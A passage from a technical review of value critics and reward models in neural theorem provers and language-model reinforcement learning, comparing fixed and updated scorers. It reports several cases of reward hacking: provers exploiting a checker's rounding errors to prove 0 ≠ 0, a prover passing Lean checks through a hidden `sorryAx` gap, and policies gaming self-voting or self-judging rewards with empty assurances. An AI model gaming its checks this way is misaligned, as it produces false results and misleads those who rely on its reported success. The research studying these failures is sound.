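Kim and Yun relate their rewards to potential-based shaping, though they don't claim its guarantee. They set the potential at the end of a proof to zero and work backwards, choosing the potential of each earlier state so that the differences match the rewards. This is possible for any list of rewards, so it guarantees nothing. If a failed proof has two sound tactics and one error, its rewards add up to −0.2, so its starting potential must be 0.2. If a successful proof of the same theorem has three tactics, its rewards add up to 3, so its starting potential must be −3. In actual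 potential-based shaping, the theorem would have the same starting potential in both proofs.

Lean's verdicts also give little information about progress. Kim and Yun describe a failed attempt at a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem was to find all functions that satisfy a certain equation. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic that can't handle a goal about an unknown function. Only `omega` received the larger penalty; the substitutions received the smaller one because they were valid, although they made no progress toward a proof. An accurate critic could have given the resulting state a low score.

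Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, also try to measure progress. Their system, LeanListener, penalises tactics that Lean rejects, rewards those it accepts and adds a term based on how many goals remain. An unfinished proof can therefore earn a positive reward. The policy has little chance to exploit this with a series of aimless tactics, because it is trained by looking only one tactic ahead from each state of a human proof. But the number of goals is a crude measure of the work left. Induction turns one goal into two and may still be the right step, so this kind of reward could undervalue it. Rajaee and colleagues still report that checking each step improved their prover's accuracy and efficiency.

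Neither study shows whether Lean's feedback makes a better reward than a learned critic. Kim and Yun say they didn't compare the two because Lean doesn't yet have the large sets of labelled steps needed to train such a critic.

### When the checker is wrong

All of this assumes that the final verdict on a proof is correct. A faulty checker, not the critic, was responsible for the false proof of 2 = 3 in the Equations environment. Lample and colleagues describe a second false proof, of 0 ≠ 0, that relied on the same approximate arithmetic.

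The exact value of cos(π/2) is 0, but the software computed it as about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which was small enough for the checker to treat as zero. The environment also had a correct rule that if √A is not zero, then A is not zero. The model applied this rule three times to the goal cos(π/2) ≠ 0, each time replacing the goal with the same claim about the square root. Taking the square root of a tiny positive number makes it larger, and after three square roots the computed value was about 0.0094, which the checker accepted as different from zero. Since the environment also had the rule cos(π/2) = 0, the model could conclude that 0 ≠ 0. It could then "prove" any two expressions equal by multiplying both by zero and cancelling the zero.

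An accurate critic would not have prevented the prover from exploiting the loophole in the checker. HTPS labels a goal 1 when the environment accepts its proof, so a critic trained on these searches would learn to score false statements highly, correctly predicting that the checker would accept their proofs. The policy would train on the false proofs as well. The remedy was to correct the checker, since retraining either model more often would only teach it the loophole sooner.

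Similar failures can occur in Lean if a system checks only that proofs compile. Bodla and Yang audited every compiled proof in their experiments and found some that depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom Lean uses in place of a missing proof. A text search for "sorry", the usual sign of a gap, had missed these proofs. They came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. Earlier work had found that this model exploited a bug in Lean 4.9.0 that let the `apply?` tactic leave a gap without the usual warning. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, the audit removed 11 of the tree search's proofs at 32 attempts per problem and 19 at 128.

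Bodla and Yang call this reward hacking, but it also happened without a critic. When the same prover wrote whole proofs with no search or critic, the audit removed 4 proofs at one budget and 8 at the other. The tree search produced more of these false proofs at both budgets. It counted every compiled proof as a success when deciding where to look next, but Bodla and Yang do not attribute the difference to the search. Because the prover's weights were fixed, the false successes only inflated its score until the audit removed them. A system that trains on its own proofs would have used them as examples for its policy to imitate.

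## Critics that predict proof length, and the shift to larger tactics

A prover can drift even when its checker is sound and its policy learns only from verified proofs. The critics in AlphaProof, NanoProof and REAP predict how many tactics a proof still needs, and their searches favour states where that number is low. But the number depends partly on how much of the proof the policy completes with each tactic. During REAP's training, proofs used fewer tactics over time, while the tactics became longer and slower to run.

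### Counting the remaining tactics

In all three systems each tactic costs 1, and the cost of a state is the number of tactics on the longest branch of the proof below it. If a tactic leaves goals g₁ to gₙ, the cost of the state s where the policy applied it is:

cost(s) = 1 + max(cost(g₁), …, cost(gₙ))

A state that one tactic finishes has a cost of 1. The critic predicts the negative of the cost, so that higher is better.

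The induction proof at the start of this report has four tactics. After `induction k`, the base case takes one more tactic and the induction step takes two, so the proof's length along its longest branch is 1 + 2 = 3.

Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the branches, which would count every tactic in the proof, is a natural alternative. They chose the longest branch because it encourages the prover to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty. Suppose a tactic splits a theorem into two goals that need 12 more tactics between them. Counting the first tactic, the longest branch has 7 tactics if each goal needs 6, and 12 if one needs 11 and the other needs 1. Adding up the branches would give 13 in both cases.

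AlphaProof turns these costs into scores between 0 and 1 using the same factor of 0.99 per tactic as REAP. A tactic that finishes the proof scores 1, and one expected to lead to a proof of 50 tactics, including itself, scores 0.61. The search usually favors high scores, but when a tactic leaves several goals, it tends to work on the hardest-looking one first, because all of them need proofs and the hardest determines the cost.

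### AlphaProof's network and training loop

AlphaProof's policy and critic share a transformer with 3 billion parameters. The encoder turns the tactic state into an internal representation. The decoder (the policy) uses this representation to write six candidate tactics at a time, and a small value head (the critic) uses it to predict the cost. The critic spreads its probability over 64 possible values instead of giving a single number. Kripner and Straka use the same approach in NanoProof and take the weighted average, so a critic that gives 70% to a cost of 3 and 30% to a cost of 10 predicts 5.1.

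The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then trained on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in mathlib, which also gave the critic its initial estimates of proof length. Reinforcement learning needed far more theorems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million Lean statements. It often produced several versions of the same problem, and the prover could train even on the mistranslated ones.

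The main training loop has four steps:

1. A program called the matchmaker picks a statement and sets a search budget. The budget starts at 250 simulations and rises after failures, up to 16,000.
2. One of many copies of the prover runs a single tree search until it settles the statement or uses up the budget.
3. The copy sends any verified proof (or disproof) to the learner, the program that updates the network, and discards failed searches.
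4. The learner trains the policy to reproduce the tactics in those proofs and the critic to predict the cost at each goal.

About 90% of the training examples come from a buffer of up to 60 million recent steps, and the rest from mathlib. The matchmaker concentrates on statements of intermediate difficulty. In the settings that Hubert and colleagues list, a statement still undecided after eight attempts gets a tenth of the normal weight, and one that the prover has proved twelve times in a row gets a thousandth. The whole loop ran for about a million training steps and used roughly 80,000 TPU-days.

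Hubert and colleagues describe the penalty as a reward of −1 for each tactic, but the policy trains by imitating tactics from finished proofs, not directly on this reward. The search steers the policy toward short proofs by trying routes with smaller penalties first, which tends to produce shorter proofs for it to imitate.

AlphaProof has a partial safeguard against large tactics. When two tactics lead to the same state, it keeps the one with the lower combined score for text length and running time. But a tactic that replaces five small ones leads to a different state than the first of the five does, so the rule never compares the two.

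A single tactic can carry out many steps of reasoning. AlphaProof's proof of an inequality from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad, which Hubert and colleagues print in full, has only two tactics. The first applies a known inequality between averages and includes five calls to `linarith`, a solver for linear inequalities, to check the conditions. The second calls a solver for nonlinear inequalities. But one proof is not enough to tell whether AlphaProof's tactics grew during training.

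### NanoProof and the removal of redundant steps

NanoProof is a much smaller prover, with 1 billion parameters, that follows AlphaProof's search closely. Kripner and Straka released its data, code and weights so that other groups can rebuild it.

NanoProof shortens each proof before training on it. It deletes one tactic, moves the next one into its place and reruns that part of the proof in Lean. If the proof still works, NanoProof keeps the deletion and starts again from the beginning, because one deletion can make another possible. This shortened a proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) from 30 tactics to 3. Many of the deleted tactics only rearranged the expression, for example by swapping the terms of a sum.

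This kind of pruning can't merge two tactics into a larger one, so it shortens a proof only by removing tactics that the proof didn't need. NanoProof also keeps its tactics small by limiting each one to 24 tokens and by splitting many of the human-written compound tactics in its supervised training data. For example, a proof nested inside a tactic becomes a separate set of steps, and a tactic that rewrites with several theorems becomes one tactic per theorem. Kripner and Straka split the tactics to make proofs easier to search, and they don't report whether tactic length changed during reinforcement learning.

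NanoProof solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems in 16 attempts, after 45 hours of reinforcement learning on four accelerators. Kripner and Straka roughly estimate that it used 90 times less computation than HTPS and 7 times less than ABEL. It scored higher than both. Three runs finished within half a percentage point of each other on the validation problems. Kripner and Straka did not test how much the pruning contributed.

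### How REAP trains its policy and critic

REAP's policy and critic share a 1.7-billion-parameter network. For each state, a separate 8-billion-parameter model retrieves eight definitions and theorems from mathlib that may be useful. The policy then writes six candidate tactics of up to 1,024 tokens each, so a REAP tactic can be more than 40 times as long as a NanoProof tactic. Each tactic can run in Lean for up to ten seconds.

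As in AlphaProof, the critic learns from verified proofs to predict the length of the rest of the proof from each state. Wang and colleagues call the five stages of reinforcement learning RL1 to RL5. The first four were full passes through the training problems, and RL5 was a later phase of 25 small batches, with eight attempts at each problem. From the fourteenth batch on, Wang and colleagues kept only the two shortest proofs of each theorem.

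The finished prover solved 79.9% of the miniF2F test problems within 32 attempts each. It also solved 33.9% of ProofNet's test problems and 21 of PutnamBench's 660 problems. Some larger open provers do better, such as the 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover, which solves 86.1% of miniF2F.

With the critic's predictions fixed at zero, the finished prover solved only two fewer miniF2F problems. Replacing the retrieval model with either of two simpler, rule-based methods reduced the total more, from 195 to 185 with one method and to 165 with the other.

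### Fewer tactics, but larger ones

Wang and colleagues compared the supervised model with the versions at the end of RL4 and RL5, giving each the same search budget.

| Measure | Supervised | RL4 | RL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in 32 attempts | 152 (62.3%) | 191 (78.3%) | 195 (79.9%) |
| Mean tactics per proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Median tactics per proof | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean nodes in the search tree | 2,368 | 162 | 119 |
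| Median tactic length (characters) | 19 | 23 | 66 |
| Tactic names per tactic | 1.38 | 1.38 | 2.80 |
| Median time to run a tactic | 12.0 ms | 15.2 ms | 43.2 ms |

The first row covers all 244 miniF2F test problems. The running times cover every tactic the searches tried, including those that failed. The other rows cover the 151 theorems that all three versions solved, using one proof of each from the earliest successful attempt. Because the theorems are the same, their difficulty can't explain the differences between versions.

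A tactic can contain other tactics, so the table includes the number of tactic names in each one. The symbol `<;>`, for example, joins two tactics into one that runs the second on every goal left by the first. It appeared in 4.5% of RL4's tactics and 23.9% of RL5's. The share of tactics with a complete proof nested inside them rose from 3.8% to 17.5%. Wang and colleagues had broken up such nested proofs in the supervised training data, so by RL5 the policy had moved away from the style it started with.

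Multiplying the mean number of tactics per proof by the mean number of names per tactic gives a rough proof size of about 30 names for the supervised model, 15.5 for RL4 and 14.6 for RL5. This assumes that the average number of names gives every tactic equal weight, which Wang and colleagues do not state, but the counts for individual solvers follow the same pattern. For example, `norm_num`, a tactic that simplifies numerical expressions, appeared 23.4 times per 100 tactics at RL4 and 48.1 times at RL5, or about 2.6 and 2.5 times per proof.

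Between the supervised model and RL4, the prover found shorter proofs, with about half as many tactics of nearly the same size. Between RL4 and RL5, the number of tactics halved again, but the total amount of work written inside them hardly changed, so each tactic was larger on average.

This later change came mainly from the longest proofs. The median stayed at two tactics, and 49% of the proofs had only one tactic in both versions. Among the 191 theorems that both versions solved, 81 proofs became shorter, 32 became longer and 78 kept the same number of tactics.

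### Better proofs or a lower count?

The larger tactics may be an improvement. RL5 solved every theorem that RL4 solved, plus four more. The share of tactics that set up the structure of an argument, mostly by stating an intermediate claim, rose from 15.9% to 35.3%. Mathematicians also often prove a useful lemma first and then finish quickly.

One theorem that Wang and colleagues examine is that the sum of the first *n* cubes equals the square of the sum of the first *n* natural numbers. RL4's proof repeatedly rearranges the algebra and starts a second induction partway through. RL5's proof uses the induction hypothesis almost at once, simplifies, and splits the remaining problem into even and odd cases. This argument is clearer, but its last line also uses `<;>` to finish both cases in a single tactic.

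The larger tactics also saved some computation. Lean ran two thirds fewer tactics in RL5's searches than in RL4's (5.99 million against 18.01 million). The average time per tactic more than doubled, from about 0.21 to 0.48 seconds, so total running time fell by only a quarter. RL5's running time was still 15% higher than the supervised model's, but RL5 solved 43 more problems. These running times exclude the time the policy took to generate the longer tactics.

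Other results suggest that the prover was partly just lowering its tactic count. The share of tactics that ran without an error fell from 61.3% at RL4 to 35.0% at RL5, and the share that took more than a second rose from 3.84% to 9.73%. Longer tactics seem to account for most of both changes, since the two versions had almost the same success rate and median running time among tactics of 64 to 127 characters.

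Four extra theorems are also weak evidence of a stronger prover. If RL4 and RL5 were equally good and differed on four theorems by chance, the same version would prove all four about one time in eight. The improvement from the supervised model to RL4 is much more convincing, because RL4 gained 40 theorems and lost one.

Wang and colleagues allow for both explanations. They describe the change as "search-interaction compression" and acknowledge that packing several operations into one tactic can make a proof appear to need less work without reducing the computation. The number of tactics is a poor measure of progress from RL4 to RL5, since most of the drop seems to come from repackaging. But calling the whole change drift would overstate it, because the later prover also used less Lean time and may have become slightly stronger.

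### What might have caused the change

Most of the growth in tactic length came before the rule of keeping only the two most efficient proofs took effect, so the rule does not explain most of it. The median length of all the tactics tried in the searches rose from 29 characters in the first batch of RL5 to 79 by the tenth. It was 84 or 85 in the three batches before the rule began, 94 in the first batch with the rule, and about the same from then on. The share of tactics that ran without an error rose from under 26% to over 31% when the rule began. The rule may therefore have favoured larger tactics that worked more reliably, though the training problems also differed between batches.

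The critic may have encouraged larger tactics by steering searches towards shorter proofs. Proofs were about one tactic shorter on average with the critic than with its predictions fixed at zero. But Wang and colleagues made this comparison only after training, when the policy had already learned to write large tactics, so it can't show what the policy would have learned without the critic.

A limited search budget favours larger tactics even without a critic. Suppose a proof needs ten small tactics, and the policy has an 80% chance of including the right one in each batch of candidates. The chance of getting all ten from the first batch at each state is about 11%. If the policy has a 20% chance of writing one large tactic that completes the proof, the large tactic succeeds nearly twice as often. Training on successful proofs would then make the large tactic more common. Wang and colleagues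 also suggest that shorter proofs help by reducing the search depth needed.

Evidence from BFS-Prover, which has no critic, suggests the opposite. Its proofs became longer during training, while its tactics grew only slightly. But the theorems also got harder as training went on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect either.

RL5 doubled the search budget, made eight attempts at each problem, updated the model after every small batch and, later, selected the proofs that took the least work. To separate the effects of these changes, researchers could restart from RL4 several times and change one thing in each run. In one run they could fix the critic's predictions at zero throughout training, and in another they could keep two successful proofs at random instead of the two that took the least work. Because Wang and colleagues trained only one model, researchers would also need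 several runs with the same settings to measure how much the result varies by chance.

### Why the kernel doesn't prevent this

Lean's kernel, which checks whether proofs are valid, still accepts a valid proof when its steps are combined into fewer tactics. For example, users can write the base case and induction step inside the `induction` tactic itself. The four-tactic proof from the start of this report would then be a single tactic, and its cost would fall from 3 to 1, but the prover would still have to work out the same argument.

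Incorrect proofs are a different problem, and stricter checking can stop them. Kripner and Straka found that an older version of the interface between NanoProof and Lean had accepted 12 incorrect proofs of miniF2F validation problems because it did not use the kernel to check what each tactic added to the proof. Checking each addition fixed this, but the same check would still accept a correct proof written as one large tactic.

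Retraining the critic more often wouldn't prevent the shift to larger tactics either. If the policy learns to prove a goal with one tactic instead of three, a critic that hasn't been retrained may still predict a proof length of 3. Retraining would correct the prediction to 1, but the search would then favour that goal more strongly, even if proving it took as much computation as before. An up-to-date critic can therefore still encourage the shift, because proof length is a poor measure of computation.

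### Charging for time or tokens

Wang and colleagues suggest that future training could account for running time, the number of tokens the policy writes, or a finer measure of a tactic's complexity. The choice of measure could change which proof the prover selects. For example, suppose three small tactics each have 10 tokens and run in 20 milliseconds, while one compound tactic that does the same job has 35 tokens and runs in 100 milliseconds.

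| Measure of cost | Three small tactics | One compound tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tactics | 3 | 1 |
| Tokens | 30 | 35 |
| Running time | 60 ms | 100 ms |

The compound tactic scores better only when the penalty is based on the number of tactics. If it ran in 40 milliseconds instead, it would also score better under a penalty on running time, because it would actually save time.

Penalising tokens would favour solvers with short names, such as `grind`, even when they run for several seconds. Penalising running time would favour long, explicit tactics that Lean can check quickly but that the policy takes longer to write. Running time also varies with the computer and its workload. Lean's internal count of computing steps, called heartbeats, should be more consistent, and REAP already uses it to stop tactics that run too long.

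Developers could combine these time or token penalties with a small fixed penalty for each tactic, since every extra step makes the search harder. They would then have to decide how many milliseconds or tokens should count as one step. A strict limit on tactic length, like NanoProof's, is simpler but rules out large tactics that would save work.

A penalty based only on finished proofs would still miss much of the computation. About 65% of the tactics that Lean ran in RL5's searches ended in an error, and these failures took longer on average than the successes. None of them appears in a finished proof, so a critic that learns only from finished proofs would never learn how much time they take. HTPS already selects the Lean proof that takes the least processor time, but that measure also leaves out failed tactics. To include them, developers would have to record the total time spent at each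 state and count all of it in the proof's penalty.

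## Fixed and co-trained reward models outside theorem proving

No prover team appears to have compared training the same policy with a fixed critic and with an updated one, keeping everything else the same. Researchers who train language models to answer questions have run such comparisons. Their scorer is usually a reward model, which rates finished answers, and they train the policy to produce answers that get high ratings.

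Fixed reward models came first, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) described their main problem. According to the survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues, the paper found that the gap between the reward model's score and true quality grows predictably as training optimises the score harder. Eventually quality falls while the score keeps rising, which is known as over-optimisation.

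Retraining the reward model is a common remedy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well it works. A large "gold" reward model replaced human raters, so quality could be measured throughout by the gold model's scores. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers, the gold model marked the better answer in each pair, and a much smaller reward model trained on those preferences. The policy then trained with the small model's scores as its reward.

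Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth in every version of the method tested. Reward models did best when they trained on the preferences from every round so far. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was also reliable, whereas policies carried over from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, even with a better reward model.

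### Cooper: updating the reward model at every step

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) compare a fixed and an updated reward model on mathematics problems with known answers. The reward model takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and gives a score between 0 and 1 for whether the solution is correct. They trained this 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 58,700 solutions on which the rule-based checker Math-Verify and a language model agreed.

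Each training step first updates the policy with GRPO, a standard method. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and makes solutions with positive results more likely.

Because of the division, if half the solutions score 0.98 and half score 0.99, training pushes towards the higher-scoring half as hard as if the scores were 0.1 and 0.9. So even when a reward model rates nearly everything close to 1, meaningless differences in its scores can keep steering the policy.

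The step then updates the reward model on pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect:

- For the correct one, Hong and colleagues pick a random solution from the policy's latest batch that Math-Verify accepts.
- For the incorrect one, an assistant language model rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer. If Math-Verify still accepts the result, the assistant tries again.

The loss for each pair is −log σ(R₊ − R₋), where R₊ and R₋ are the reward model's raw scores for the correct and incorrect solutions and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the correct solution scores 2 higher. If the system can't build a valid pair for a problem, it skips that problem in the reward model's update.

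The positive labels are more reliable than the check on the negative ones. In a test on 1,098 solutions, 345 of the 360 that Math-Verify accepted were correct. It also rejected 204 correct solutions, often because it couldn't extract the answer, so 28% of its rejections were mistakes. Like a failed proof search, a rejection is weak evidence that something is wrong. Cooper can still use these rejections because the assistant has deliberately made the solution wrong before Math-Verify checks it.

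Hong and colleagues trained two small language models on 10,000 problems in three ways: with Math-Verify as the reward, with the fixed reward model, and with the updated one. The table shows their accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.63% | 29.58% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.55% | 34.20% |
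| Fixed reward model | 29.70% | 20.70% |
| Updated reward model | 58.05% | 34.88% |

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy rose to about 58%, then dropped below 52% around step 120, while its average reward jumped to nearly 1. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

The size of the collapse is uncertain. Hong and colleagues don't explain how the drop to "below 52%" relates to the 29.70% in their results, which may have been measured later in the run. They also report an average of 38.91% for this policy over five benchmarks, but its five scores average 29.2%. The collapse itself is hard to doubt because it happened with both language models.

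Ordinary accuracy tests would not have predicted that one policy would collapse and the other wouldn't. On a benchmark of solutions from other language models, the reward model was 89.42% accurate before the policy's training began, and the updated version stayed near 89.7% throughout. The outcome depended on how each version scored the solutions that its policy was writing during training.

Updating the reward model produced a much smaller gain over using the Math-Verify rule alone. The Qwen policy's lead was half a percentage point, or two or three problems out of 500. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of newer data, because the updated reward model was trained on more data too. A third version, trained on the same number of extra pairs but all from the original policy, could have separated the two effects.

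### Measuring a scorer as it goes out of date

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, come closer to isolating the effect of a changing policy. Their policy judges two answers to a question by writing a critique and picking the better answer. With only two choices, it can easily guess right, and in a test of several leading models, 20–30% of the correct picks came with a flawed critique. The researchers therefore give a reward of 1 for the right pick and a bonus if the critique makes the same main points as a human's.

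Human critiques are expensive and cover only part of the data, so a second model called MetaRM predicts the bonus for the rest. The offline version trains on critiques from the initial policy and then stays fixed. At every step, the online version first trains on the policy's latest critiques of examples that have a human critique, then scores the others.

Wang and colleagues tracked the accuracy of both versions on held-out examples as the policy trained. The two started out about equally accurate, but the offline version gradually got worse while the online version stayed accurate. Because the offline version never changed, its decline must have come from changes in the critiques it was scoring. Policies trained with the online version also did better across the benchmarks than those trained with the offline version, and about as well as policies trained with human critiques for all the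 data.

The labels in this test are imperfect because another language model judges whether two critiques make the same points. Its labels matched the researchers' hand labels on 45 of 49 examples. Random labelling errors would lower both curves, but they wouldn't easily explain why only one fell.

Updating MetaRM made training moderately slower. A training step for the 7-billion-parameter policy took 196 seconds, compared with 156 seconds when the only reward was for the right pick. Updating and running MetaRM took 41 seconds, and most of the critique comparison overlapped with other computation.

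### Is the final scorer the best one throughout?

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether developers can save the final version of an updated scorer and use it from the start next time, as they could if updating only made the scorer better. The tasks are creative writing and roleplay, where no rule can check the answer. A language model with fixed weights scores each response against written criteria. Every five training steps, an automated designer looks for problems in recent responses and scores, then proposes changes to the criteria or to how the system combines them. It tests each proposal on the same responses and keeps the current system if none is better.

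| Scoring system | Roleplay | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.9 | 54.9 |
| Starting system throughout | 59.9 | 56.3 |
| Final system throughout | 60.6 | 56.3 |
| Revised every five steps | 65.7 | 57.0 |

On roleplay, a policy trained with the final scoring system from the start ended slightly below the untrained model, while the policy whose scoring system kept changing gained nearly five points. On writing, the two policies differed by only 0.7 points. These scores are averages from three language-model judges, so they may share some of the scoring system's errors.

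Li and colleagues conclude that the scoring system has to evolve with the policy. There are at least two possible explanations. Rules written for a trained policy's habits may not help an untrained policy choose between its responses, or the second policy may have found new weaknesses in the final system that went unrepaired because the system was now fixed. Running the designer again from the final system would help distinguish these explanations.

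A scorer can also stop being useful without rewarding bad responses. If it gives every response to a question the same score, those responses give GRPO no training signal. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) studies a language model that alternates between improving its answers and improving its scoring criteria, and finds that better criteria don't necessarily give more informative rewards as the policy changes. The criteria may be too coarse to distinguish the answers, or the answers may have become too similar.

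### When the policy and scorer go wrong together

Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy and an evaluator may settle on the same shortcuts if they adapt to each other without outside evidence. Retraining would then preserve the exploitation instead of removing it.

The clearest example comes from training without known correct answers. One method asks the policy the same question several times and treats its most common answer as correct. The policy can then earn full reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares three sources for these labels. When the labels came from the current policy's majority vote, their accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. Labels from a fixed teacher model stayed about as accurate as they were at the start. Labels from a teacher whose weights were a slowly updated running average of the policy's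 became steadily more accurate. This teacher could benefit from the policy's progress without immediately picking up each new mistake.

The collapse can be sudden. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of its own votes and confidence. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 56.6% to 1.1% in 20 training steps.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, use a judge that shares all its weights with the policy. After the model solves a problem, they ask it whether the answer is correct and base the reward on the probability it assigns to "Yes". Accuracy on GSM8K at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with the true answers. Judging with a frozen copy of the original model worked about as well as judging with the current one.

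When training continued for much longer with the live judge, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Adding three frozen judges from other model families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

That result doesn't show how much the judge's own changes contributed. The policy's tricks also worked on the frozen judges, so the policy may have found a weakness that most language models already had. Rentschler and Roberts could check by having the original model judge the late solutions. If it accepted them too, the policy could have fooled the live judge even if that judge had never changed.

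Giving the judge the true answers to a small share of the problems made a large difference to accuracy. Accuracy stayed stable in the long run with answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly with answers to 1%.

Outside evidence may not be enough if the policy can still gain by pushing its score ever higher. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, saw this problem in a video generator. They kept retraining its reward model on the generator's latest videos, together with real videos labelled as good or bad. In one run, a measure of motion rose from 68.1 to 89.7, then fell to 19.4 by step 750 as the videos became nearly still.

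Their full method changes the generator's goal. It stops rewarding a generated video once its score reaches that of a matching real one, and it pulls generated videos towards the real ones in the reward model's features. With these changes, the motion score was 86.7 at step 600. This run might also have collapsed later, but in another run without the changes, at a higher learning rate, the score had already fallen to 16.7 by step 450.

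### What carries over to provers

Whether a mathematical answer is correct doesn't depend on which policy wrote it, so the scores a reward model should give stay the same throughout training. The reward model becomes outdated because the policy writes answers unlike those in the model's training data. For a critic, the scores it should give also change as the prover improves. This strengthens the case for updating the critic but makes its old labels less reliable. Wolf and colleagues could safely combine preferences from every round because the gold model's judgments never changed.

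The measured collapses are weak evidence of how badly a stale critic would hurt a system like GPT-f or HTPS, because the policy in all these experiments trains directly on the scorer's output, while such systems imitate only verified proofs. The experiments are more comparable to a prover that receives a shaping reward from its critic, especially if the critic's last score counts toward the reward.

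Lean's kernel is a more dependable source of positive labels than Math-Verify, but negative labels are harder to get in Lean. Cooper can turn a correct solution into a negative example by altering it, because the reference answer determines which answers are wrong. In Lean, however, changing a number in a provable goal might produce another provable goal. To be sure that the new goal has no proof, the prover would have to prove its negation, as AlphaProof sometimes does for whole statements.

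Rentschler and Roberts's success with 1% of the true answers may not transfer to theorem proving. A true answer can expose a mistake on a problem that the policy got wrong, but the kernel's positive labels cover only goals that the prover has proved. A critic's most damaging mistakes may be about goals that the prover hasn't proved.

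## Updating the critic, relabelling its data, or doing without it

The simplest way to keep a critic up to date as the policy changes is to retrain it after each round of searches. Developers can also replace outdated labels by searching old goals again, prove that some goals are false, or drop the critic and rank states by the policy's own probabilities.

### Retraining after each round

In Li and colleagues' proof-repair system, each version of the critic guides the searches used to train the next one. The critic starts as a copy of the trained prover with an added score output, and its weights are then trained separately from the policy's. The second network takes extra memory but adds less than 0.1% to the running time, because the critic processes each failed proof once while the policy generates thousands of tokens to repair it.

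The critic starts from the trained policy, so the policy had apparently finished its own training by then. If so, the rounds correct only for the shift caused by guiding the search with a critic. Such a search reaches different failed proofs from a random search, and the next critic learns from those.

Li and colleagues compared the critic with random selection, using versions of Kimina-Prover (8 billion parameters) and Goedel-Prover-V2 (32 billion) that they had trained to make repairs. The table gives the results with 64 attempts per problem.

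| Benchmark | Kimina, random | Kimina, critic | Goedel, random | Goedel, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F test | 81.15% | 81.97% | 84.43% | 86.89% |
| ProofNet | 15.63% | 15.36% | 23.72% | 24.26% |
| MathOlympiadBench | 8.61% | 8.61% | 30.28% | 34.44% |
| PutnamBench (problems solved) | 17 | 20 | 63 | 63 |

The critic helped in five of the eight comparisons, made no difference in two, and led to one fewer solved problem in the other. Its largest gain was 15 more problems solved, out of the 360 in MathOlympiadBench. It also helped with harder problems. Of the 38 miniF2F problems that the original Goedel-Prover-V2 had failed to solve in 64 attempts, the repair version solved 7 with random selection and 10 with the critic.

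Further training of the policy made a bigger difference on PutnamBench. Expert iteration raised the larger prover's total from 47 problems to 63, with random selection used both before and after. These results don't show whether the later rounds of critic training were worthwhile, because they compare the critic only with random selection. A comparison with the first critic, which learned only from random searches, would help answer that.

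*InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang et al., 2024) retrained both the policy and the critic after each round. The critic started with about 8,000 preference pairs (pairs of states with the better one marked). These came from the searches of an earlier policy, InternLM2-StepProver, so the critic was out of date from the start. By the final round it had 454,000 pairs to learn from.

The critic chose the better state in 78.0% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With 256 attempts per problem, it raised the share of miniF2F test problems solved from 59.4% to 65.9%, a gain of about 16 problems. This again compares using a critic with using none. Even a comparison with the original critic would leave some doubt about whether newer data helped, because the final critic also had more than 50 times as much data.

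*HUNYUANPROVER* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a Tencent prover with two kinds of trained critic. One estimates whether a state leads to a proof. It learns from search trees guided by the previous critic, where a state is labelled +1 if the search reached a proof from it and −1 otherwise. This treats unproved states much as GPT-f did. The other, the distance critic, predicts how many tactics remain, up to 64. It first predicts which half of the range the number falls in, then keeps halving the range, so a mistake in the last few steps changes the estimate only slightly.

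Both critics learn from searches that the prover has run, so they need no human labels. Best-first search expands each state only once and relies entirely on the critic's score to choose the next one. Li and colleagues, who built HunyuanProver, warn that such a search inherits any bias in the critic. They also tried a tree search that can return to a state. It samples more tactics at states where the critic's score changes sharply further down the tree, so it puts more effort into states whose first score may have been wrong.

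*MPS-Prover* also attributes inefficient searches in existing provers to biased guidance. It combines a learned critic with hand-written rules so that the critic's errors don't determine every step.

### Searching old goals again

Retraining on new searches teaches the critic about the states that the current policy reaches, but its training data may still contain outdated labels. Reanalyse, a version of DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, updates old labels without playing new games. It takes positions from stored games, searches them again with the latest network and trains on the results.

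A prover could do the same with stored goals. Suppose an early search failed to prove a goal and left it with a label of 0.15. If a search with the current policy proves the goal, the label becomes 1. If the new search also fails, the label becomes that search's average value, which at least reflects what the current prover can find. That average is still a bootstrapped target, so errors from an earlier critic can survive relabelling.

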